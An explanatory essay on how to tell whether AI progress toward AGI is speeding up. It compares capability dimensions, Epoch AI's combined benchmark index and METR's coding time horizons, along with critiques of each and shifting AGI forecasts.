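# Which AI capability to track when asking whether progress towards AGI is speeding up

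## Why "is AI speeding up?" needs a chosen capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and forecasters inside and outside those companies try to predict when they will succeed. Much of the forecasters' evidence comes from testing new AI models as they appear and checking whether AI is improving faster than it used to.

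Researchers usually compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Forecasters mostly compare frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. When a quantity grows by multiplication, researchers often quote its doubling time, which is how long it would take to double at its current growth rate. When the doubling time gets shorter, progress on that measure is accelerating.

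In November 2026, analysts looking at much the same months formed very different impressions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked instead at records of how AI performs on research work inside OpenAI. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete four times out of five grew far more slowly than expected from the benchmark trends.

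These findings are compatible because they concern different questions about speed. METR's evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers at one company, while Naam's came from ordinary working assignments, many of them vague, at another.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as met when overall capabilities are advancing, or are about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Neither claim can be checked until someone decides what counts as "overall capabilities".

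### Faster models and earlier dates

"AI is speeding up" can mean that models are improving faster than they used to. It can also mean that forecasters have moved their AI timelines (their predicted dates for AGI or some other milestone) earlier. People often treat these meanings as interchangeable, but the two trends diverged in 2025.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that August how fast METR's time horizon was growing. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and roughly 210 over the longer record, so models were improving faster on that measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said he broadly agreed with Greenblatt's reading. Yet that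 same month he moved his median date for AGI, the date by which he gives it even odds, from 2028 to the end of 2029. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

This was consistent. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend, but time horizons were still well short of eight hours. A forecast already includes an expected rate of progress, so its date changes when progress differs from that rate, and progress can speed up yet still be slower than expected.

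Other forecasters followed the same pattern. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* collects repeated forecasts by named individuals and finds that most moved their AGI dates closer during 2023 and 2024, then further away during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their date closer again. The pessimism of 2025 was probably excessive. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that even on the most pessimistic reading of the benchmark data, AI was advancing as fast in late 2025 as it ever had. Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most people had expected slower progress than they got.

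Forecast dates can also move because a forecaster changes the method, even when AI systems have not changed. The revised model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor, in significant part because it assumed less help from AI along the way.

By November 2026 the two meanings led to the same answer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and they named the speed-up METR had measured as the biggest reason. But they needed a model of how AI research works to turn that rate into a date.

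A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on which capability counts as AGI. The forecasts in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* are for AI that can automate most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than humans, but the collection interprets this loosely enough to include both a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote work. Some of the apparent disagreement about dates therefore comes from forecasting different capabilities.

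### From the question to a verdict

Answering "is AI speeding up?" with a yes or no requires several decisions. The person asking first has to pick a capability dimension, which is the ability whose growth they care about, such as coding or solving unfamiliar puzzles. They then need a measure, which is the test, index or statistic that puts a number on that ability. Finally, someone has to decide how to draw a conclusion about rates from a series of those numbers.

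Which capability to track should depend on what people want to know. An employer wondering about office jobs and a security official worried about hacking have little reason to track the same one. In practice, analysts often start from whatever data exist, which is how a result about programming tests gets reported as a result about AI in general.

Choosing a capability doesn't settle how to measure it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues strongly that no test is identical to the ability behind it. In coding, for example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon on one class of easily checked software tasks at around 20 times the figure from METR's set of tasks. Results on a single test can also depend on the success rate chosen. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*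 places Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend line at a 50% success rate, but on the line or just below it at 80%.

Even when the measure is fixed, the answer depends on which models are included. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks that reading fails once the company's unreleased models are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

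Whether progress is speeding up depends just as much on the earlier period used for comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with earlier models. It finds that progress became two to three times faster in 2024 on three of its four measures. METR's slow baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Zvi, and most of that falls within the period Epoch AI counts as fast.

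### An invented example

Suppose a company releases three models, a year apart, and tests each on coding and on puzzles of a kind it has never seen.

| | Coding time horizon | Unfamiliar puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 hour | 20% |
| Second model, a year later | 4 hours | 30% |
| Third model, a year after that | 32 hours | 35% |

The coding horizon doubles twice in the first year, from one hour to four, and three times in the second, from four hours to 32. The doubling time drops from six months to four, so progress in coding is speeding up. On the puzzles, the models gain ten percentage points in the first year and five in the second, so progress there is slowing down.

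Nobody in this story has made a mistake or hidden anything. An analyst who tracks coding will report acceleration and one who tracks puzzles will report the reverse. Averaging the two would give a single answer, but only after someone had decided how many puzzle points a doubling of the coding horizon is worth. (Whether equal steps on either scale stand for equal gains in ability is a further problem.)

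A forecaster could also have expected the third model to reach 64 hours, in which case she would see coding accelerate but might reasonably move her AGI date later.

### Coding, or the path to AGI

Coding is the most popular capability to track, for good reason. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, so results are easy to get and hard to dispute. Automatic checking also makes coding easy to improve. In the training method Wiblin describes, a model makes many attempts at a problem, software checks them, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Companies have also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because the companies want to automate their own research.

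The ability with the best measurements is also the one developers work hardest to improve, so it is probably not typical. It is also only part of the goal. Wiblin notes that as AI companies automate coding, it makes up a shrinking share of their staff's work, and other parts of the job could lag by years. *METR Time Horizons* calls METR's test the best single benchmark available, but says models could max it out without AGI following.

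The obvious alternative, tracking progress on the expected path to AGI, requires some theory of where that path goes. Without one, nobody can say how far AI has come along the path, which is what people want to know.

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, gives two such theories in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, where AGI means AI that can cost-effectively replace humans at more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, models keep getting impressive results on neat, self-contained problems, but messy work requires breakthroughs that come only every few years, and 2035 passes without upheaval. In his fast scenario, AI tools speed up AI research, and new techniques let models learn continuously and handle real-world context. Coding and mathematics scores rise steeply in both scenarios, so we can't use them to determine which one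 we are in. Newman therefore looks at other indicators, such as whether AI agents can pursue a goal for hours when there is no clear right answer.

The AI Futures Project works from a different theory, in which AI first takes over coding and then acquires the judgement to choose good experiments. Under that theory, coding deserves heavy weight. But theories can be wrong. Newman's slow scenario had agents performing poorly until well past 2030, whereas Wiblin reports that programmers were giving them substantial projects by December 2025, with no visible progress on continuous learning. Tracking coding doesn't depend on a theory until someone uses it to draw a conclusion about AGI.

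### Speed and distance

Even a perfect measure of speed would not give an arrival date. In his late-2024 essay *AI is Racing Forward*, Newman says people argue over whether AI is a speedboat or a rowboat crossing a lake, when it may be a speedboat crossing the Pacific. He thought progress was astonishingly quick but AGI was still not near.

Newman's argument that AGI is a long way off starts from what tests leave out. People judge AI on passing the bar exam because that is easier to score than practising law, and they don't think to test it on managing a room of eight-year-olds. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or worked with a teammate, and can't do either. One reader objected that several of Newman's examples show a lack of access to cameras,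 records or authority more than a lack of intelligence. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but the main point holds because we learn little from a test about abilities it doesn't require.

Suppose that AGI, in the invented example, requires both a coding horizon of 2,048 hours, about a working year, and a score of 95% on the puzzles. Coding needs six more doublings, which would take three years at the old pace of two a year and two years at the new pace of three a year. The puzzle score needs to rise by 60 points, which would take twelve years at five points a year, on the crude assumption that progress is linear. Because AGI requires both abilities, the acceleration in coding brings it no closer.

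Real forecasts have the same structure. Greenblatt took a doubling time of 170 days, set the target at month-long tasks done with 80% reliability, and calculated that reaching it would take four years. A different target would have given a different date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. That removes about one and a half doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by roughly half a year even if models improve no faster.

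### Five criteria for a good dimension

The criteria below for choosing a capability cover both the capability itself and the measures available for it, because a capability that nobody can measure is not much use for detecting acceleration.

1. Bearing on the question. Growth in the ability should change what a sensible person believes about the thing they asked. Coding bears strongly on when AI will automate programming and less directly on when it will run a business.

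2. Range from weak to strong models. If old models all score zero, or new ones all score full marks, there is no slope to compare. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* finds that models now saturate within months tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Epoch AI named the shortage of benchmarks spanning enough models as the limiting factor in its own study.

3. Comparability over time. Designers replace saturated tests with harder ones, and, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* complains, the new scores don't connect to the old. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, had to drop one well-known index in November 2026 because its latest version re-scored only the newest models.

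4. Resistance to being trained for. A company that targets a test can raise the score without raising the wider ability by as much. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. This is suggestive at best, since Epoch AI had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models.

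5. Promptness. The signal should arrive while it is still useful. A benchmark can yield a score within days of a model's release, but effects on the wider economy have to wait for firms to adopt the technology, and Newman warns that inertia and regulation could hold adoption back even while the models race ahead.

These criteria conflict, because tests that give quick, comparable scores tend to be ones developers can train for, while the results people care about most arrive late and are messy. The AI Futures Project faced this trade-off when it compared three ways of predicting automated coding. It gave most weight to uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up human coders, largely because it could say more clearly what level of uplift would correspond to full automation. Time horizon was easier to measure than uplift and reflected coding ability more directly than company revenue did.

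## Tracking general ability with a combined index

An analyst can avoid having to choose one skill by combining results from dozens of tests of mathematics, coding, common sense, image reading and other skills into a single score for general ability. If that score starts rising faster, it is hard to object that the analyst picked a skill that happened to be speeding up.

A combined score also covers a wider range of ability than a single benchmark. Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

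Combining test scores makes sense because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others, so a single number per model keeps much of the information. Greg Burnham notes in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that Google launched Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which it led, and that such tables are now common. The best-known combined index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

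### How the index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles a technique for comparing people who answered different exam questions. Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope depends on how varied the questions are. If they are all about equally hard, α is high and scores shoot from near zero to near full marks over a small rise in capability. If easy and hard questions are mixed, α is low and scores rise gradually.

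Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Here are the scores the formula predicts on WinoGrande and on a hypothetical harder test.

| | GPT-4 (C = 1.60) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (D = 0, α = 1) | 83% | 93% |
| Invented harder test (D = 2.5, α = 4) | 3% | 65% |

For GPT-4 on the harder test, α(C − D) is 4 × (1.60 − 2.5) = −3.6, and σ(−3.6) is about 0.03. The same gap in capability produces a gain of 10 percentage points on one test and 62 on the other, so raw scores are a poor guide to how fast capability is improving.

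In practice the analyst starts with the scores and has to work backwards. Suppose an old model has taken only WinoGrande and GPT-5 has taken only the harder test. A third model that has taken both can connect them. If it scores 88% on WinoGrande, its capability must be about 2. If it then scores 12% on the harder test, that test's difficulty must be about 2.5. GPT-5's 65% on the harder test now puts it at 2.65, on the same scale as the old model, although the two have no test in common. (This takes the slopes as known. Estimating them as well requires many overlapping results.)

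Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is fewer than one in five of the possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then chose the values of C, D and α that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. They didn't use release dates in this step, so any tendency for newer models to come out higher is a result of the benchmark scores rather than an assumption of the method.

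The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. The predictions stay the same if ten is added to every C and D, which leaves C − D unchanged, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. The paper fixes the scale with its WinoGrande values. Epoch AI's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one of the paper's units worth roughly 24 index points. A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

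The index can still be used to compare speeds, because the ratio of two speeds doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit. If one kettle heats twice as fast as another in Celsius, it also does so in Fahrenheit. But a claim that the index has risen twice as fast as before does depend on the assumption that equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability.

The formula fits the data decently, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Ho and colleagues also checked the index against METR's time horizons. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to test. When Epoch AI launched the public index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

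### The bend in 2024

To look for acceleration, Epoch AI took the highest score any model had reached at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. It then fitted two connected straight lines to these scores, and the best fit had them meeting on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so some speed-up looks likely, but the central estimate of roughly a doubling is uncertain.

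Only 17 of Epoch AI's 149 models set a new record, and those 17 alone determine the lines. Six came before the break, and four of those date from before 2023, a period for which Epoch AI advises caution because the estimates are so uncertain. For example, Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, has a score of 104 with an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says its conclusions do not change substantially without the early models. Without them, though, the slow period consists largely of the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, when no model beat GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus did so by less than a point.

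Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month using their own data, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. In tests on simulated data, their method detected a doubling of speed within two or three months under realistic conditions, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories that contained no acceleration. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm. There is some such evidence in this case, because the break came a few months before the first reasoning models. However, Epoch AI later compared four measures and found that several kinds of accelerating curve fit about as well as a clean break.

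In a newer analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI separates reasoning models from non-reasoning models instead of splitting the record at a date. The top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The two periods overlap, so the 6-point rate is not simply the rate of progress before reasoning models. When the first reasoning models appeared, their trend line was already almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models. Some of the apparent acceleration in the earlier analysis may therefore have been a single jump.

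The record score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about 15 points a year, and Epoch AI describes the trend since September 2024 as linear. On this index, general ability is improving faster than it did in 2023, but progress had not sped up further by summer 2026. METR's finding of acceleration at Anthropic does not contradict this, because it covered one company and included unreleased models.

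A modest change in pace might also take time to show up in the index. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. That range spans ten points, which is more than eight months of progress at the current rate. A model released then could be several months ahead of the trend and still fall within the range.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

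The method shows a larger improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is odd because many people found the later step less impressive. When Ho and colleagues extended their data to years before 2023, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61, so the earlier step was 0.61 units and the later one 0.99. They describe the later step as "possibly twice as large", although on these numbers it is about 1.6 times as large.

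They offer two explanations. First, there were many more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as GPT-4o and o3, so users saw the improvement in smaller steps. This would explain people's muted reaction even if the result is correct. Second, the estimates for early models are especially unreliable because the earlier years added only about 100 scores, so the result itself could be wrong.

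There is more reason to doubt the number than the paper mentions. Its "GPT-3" is text-davinci-001, a version tuned to follow instructions that OpenAI introduced around the start of 2022. The original 2020 model would probably have scored lower, making the first step bigger. The choice of version also affects which step looks faster. GPT-4 came about 14 months after the tuned GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so on those dates progress per year was slower in the second step. If we count from the original GPT-3's release in May 2020 but keep the tuned version's score, progress was faster in the second step. The comparison is a useful warning against judging progress by how a launch felt, but it is poor evidence for acceleration.

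Users may also have been responding to something real that the index omits, such as a model's speed or price. Ho and colleagues point out that both can affect people's sense of a model.

### Whether one number is enough

Everything so far treats a model's ability as a single quantity. Ho and colleagues say that this is not true and that they assumed it for simplicity. The errors in their predictions show where the assumption fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its general score predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse.

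In an analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first sum accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average, and Burnham calls it general capability. The second accounted for only slightly more variation than it would in random data, and the rest were consistent with noise.

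The second factor gives positive weight to tests of carrying out tasks on a computer, such as OSWorld and a simulated workplace called The Agent Company. It gives negative weight to tests of understanding video and judging physics from pictures, and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham named the factor "Claudiness" after a colleague recognized the pattern as Claude's. The five models with the highest scores on it were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5.

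Claudiness is a small threat to the index. Burnham had to fill in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than they are, but the pattern he found has partly held up. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still do better on software engineering than their general scores imply. The gap in mathematics may be closing. The math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores, which is less than a month of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

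The choice of tests is a bigger worry. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without any change in the models. To test the effect of the selection, they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times. The median rate of progress fell only from 0.55 units a year to 0.54. They also compared benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with benchmarks on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that small changes to the list matter little, but every random selection came from the same collection, so none could include an ability that the collection doesn't test.

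Whether that matters depends on why scores rise together. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages, but giving a child bigger shoes doesn't improve their vocabulary. Burnham describes two possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay for work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

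The difference matters a lot when using the index to think about AGI. A faster rise in the deep world is evidence about abilities that nobody has tested, but in the contingent world it shows only that companies are more quickly improving the abilities they work on, and other abilities could stay the same. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's effort on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better check would be whether scores on an unusual test that no company has trained for follow the general score. But outsiders don't know what the companies have trained on, so they can't be sure which tests qualify.

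## Tracking coding ability

Coding ability is narrower than a combined index, but it can be measured in a more meaningful unit. METR expresses its time horizon in hours of skilled human work, so even readers unfamiliar with benchmarks can form some idea of what a two-hour horizon involves.

Researchers can time a programmer on a coding task, give a model the same task, and have a computer check whether the model succeeded, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Measuring tasks by how long they take a programmer also works for both very weak and very strong models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds, and the best models of 2026 have horizons of many hours.

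Coding is also part of how companies build AI. METR chose its original tasks to represent the kinds of work in which AI could assist AI research, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Faster progress in coding could therefore speed up progress in other abilities, while getting better at translating poetry does little to help build later models.

METR's chart of time horizons has become very influential. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for higher scores and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off.

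### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the reasoning behind it. AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together, so longer jobs should be harder for them. METR found that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

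The method needs tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170 tasks, including 66 that take a person one to 30 seconds. Most of the tasks that take between one minute and 16 hours came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. A third set, RE-Bench, added research engineering problems that can take an expert a working day.

METR times people with relevant expertise on these tasks. It excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks METR has no human times, so it uses an estimate.

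Each model then attempts the same tasks repeatedly, and software marks the attempts. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that METR's method belongs to the same family as Epoch AI's. The main difference is that Epoch AI works out difficulty from the models' scores, while METR uses human working time.

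For an invented model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7, the curve predicts these success rates:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The gap can be much wider for real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which is about the same as that of older models.

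Opus 4.5's results don't necessarily show that it improved only on long tasks, because the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, explains why in a list of limitations on METR's website. The curve used to estimate both horizons has only two adjustable numbers, h and β. If a new model does better on very long tasks and no worse on short ones, the best-fitting curve can become flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon. This may partly explain why a model can be above the trend at 50% but not at 80%, as Todd found with Claude Opus 4.6.

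METR estimates the rate of progress by plotting the horizons of frontier models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### The starting date changes the answer

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said that growth might have sped up since 2024.

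In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15, for a total of 228. A table in the announcement gives doubling times for three periods on both versions of the suite.

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 196 days in the last column relies on their old estimates.)

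A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by between three and four each year, 131 days by about seven, and 89 days by about 17. On both suites, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, as we would expect if progress were accelerating. The trend since 2019 includes the fast years after 2024, so progress before 2024 was probably slower than one doubling every 196 days.

But some of the difference comes from where the periods start. METR's new estimates for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out this flat stretch, and starting just after a lull shortens the doubling time. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but none for the trend since 2024, which is based on even fewer models.

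The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The estimate for the period since 2023 was about a fifth shorter on the new suite than on the old one, although the models were mostly the same. The estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a much smaller effect.

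If changing the tasks can shorten the measured doubling time by a fifth, a change of that size between two periods is weak evidence of acceleration. The drop from 196 days to 89 is far larger, and the original suite shows a similar drop. Progress on these tasks probably sped up around 2024, but the 89-day figure is uncertain.

Kwa considers the long-run slope, a doubling every six or seven months, one of the most important numbers in the original paper, and much more important than the exact horizon of any particular model. But he also says horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or a doubling every three and a half months.

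### Too few long tasks

Shashwat Goel objects in *How to game the METR plot* that the recent part of the trend depends on very little data. During 2025, frontier models had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

A few tasks can change a horizon estimate a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests, and this lowered the whole curve. Goel suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model on such material for safety reasons. If so, that decision lowered the estimate of the model's general coding ability.

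Goel also suspected that METR's choice of curve made steady exponential growth almost inevitable. This part of the criticism has not held up well. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve and still found an exponential trend. Another reader used a method that assumes no particular curve and got a similar trend with wider intervals. (Whether growth in hours exaggerates growth in the underlying scores is a separate question.)

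METR acknowledges that it has too few long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR has measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

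Uncertainty about human times matters less for the long-run trend. Kwa argues that moderate errors would barely change the doubling time because the tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by varying how the analysis treats human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

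The uncertainty could matter more for acceleration. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could misjudge the speed-up in 2025 if it consistently over- or underestimates the length of long tasks. Suppose a model's measured horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the tasks METR labels as eight hours really take people four, there were only two doublings, or one every six months. Underestimating the length of long tasks could instead hide some of the acceleration.

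ErnestScribbler notes a related bias that would arise if METR used stronger programmers for harder tasks. These programmers would finish faster, making the hard tasks look shorter than they are and the growth in horizons look slower. The available data aren't enough to test whether this happened.

Nathan Witkin makes a broader complaint about the human times in *Against the METR graph*, where he says METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. Kwa agrees that different people would have produced different times, and that top engineers at AI companies would be faster than METR's testers. However, if a different sample were twice as fast at everything, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin's objection therefore casts more doubt on the hours on the chart than on its slope.

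### Wide error bars

METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Intervals used to range from about half to about twice the central estimate, but they have widened as models approach the limits of the suite.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measure can't distinguish models that are plainly different. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously better, yet their intervals overlap substantially. Kwa's partial answer is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an unlucky selection of tasks shifts their estimates in the same direction, and comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. He still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a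 new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Errors this large make acceleration hard to detect over short periods. Over several years, horizons have grown by factors of hundreds or thousands, so a twofold error at either end changes the estimated growth rate only modestly. Over six months, the same error could account for the whole apparent speed-up.

### Tidy tasks and real programming

Even a precise measurement would cover only a particular kind of programming. Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and ordinary work. Software scores every task, and models don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few of the tasks require making good use of a limited resource or carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it may not be clear what needs doing, goals can change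 partway through, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

The people METR timed were also new to each problem. To measure the effect of this, METR asked outside contractors to repeat jobs that its own engineers had done in their normal work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A model that can do a task that takes a newcomer an hour may therefore be doing only what someone who knows the code could do in several minutes. The difference is probably smaller for long tasks, because a newcomer has time to learn the code during a month of work.

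METR also rated how messy its tasks were and found fairly similar trends on the tidier and messier ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of the tasks were very messy.

These differences matter a lot for judging what AI can do at work, but less directly for measuring acceleration. If realistic conditions cut every model's horizon to a tenth, the line on the chart would move down but keep the same slope. Tidy tasks misrepresent acceleration only if the gap between tidy and messy work is changing.

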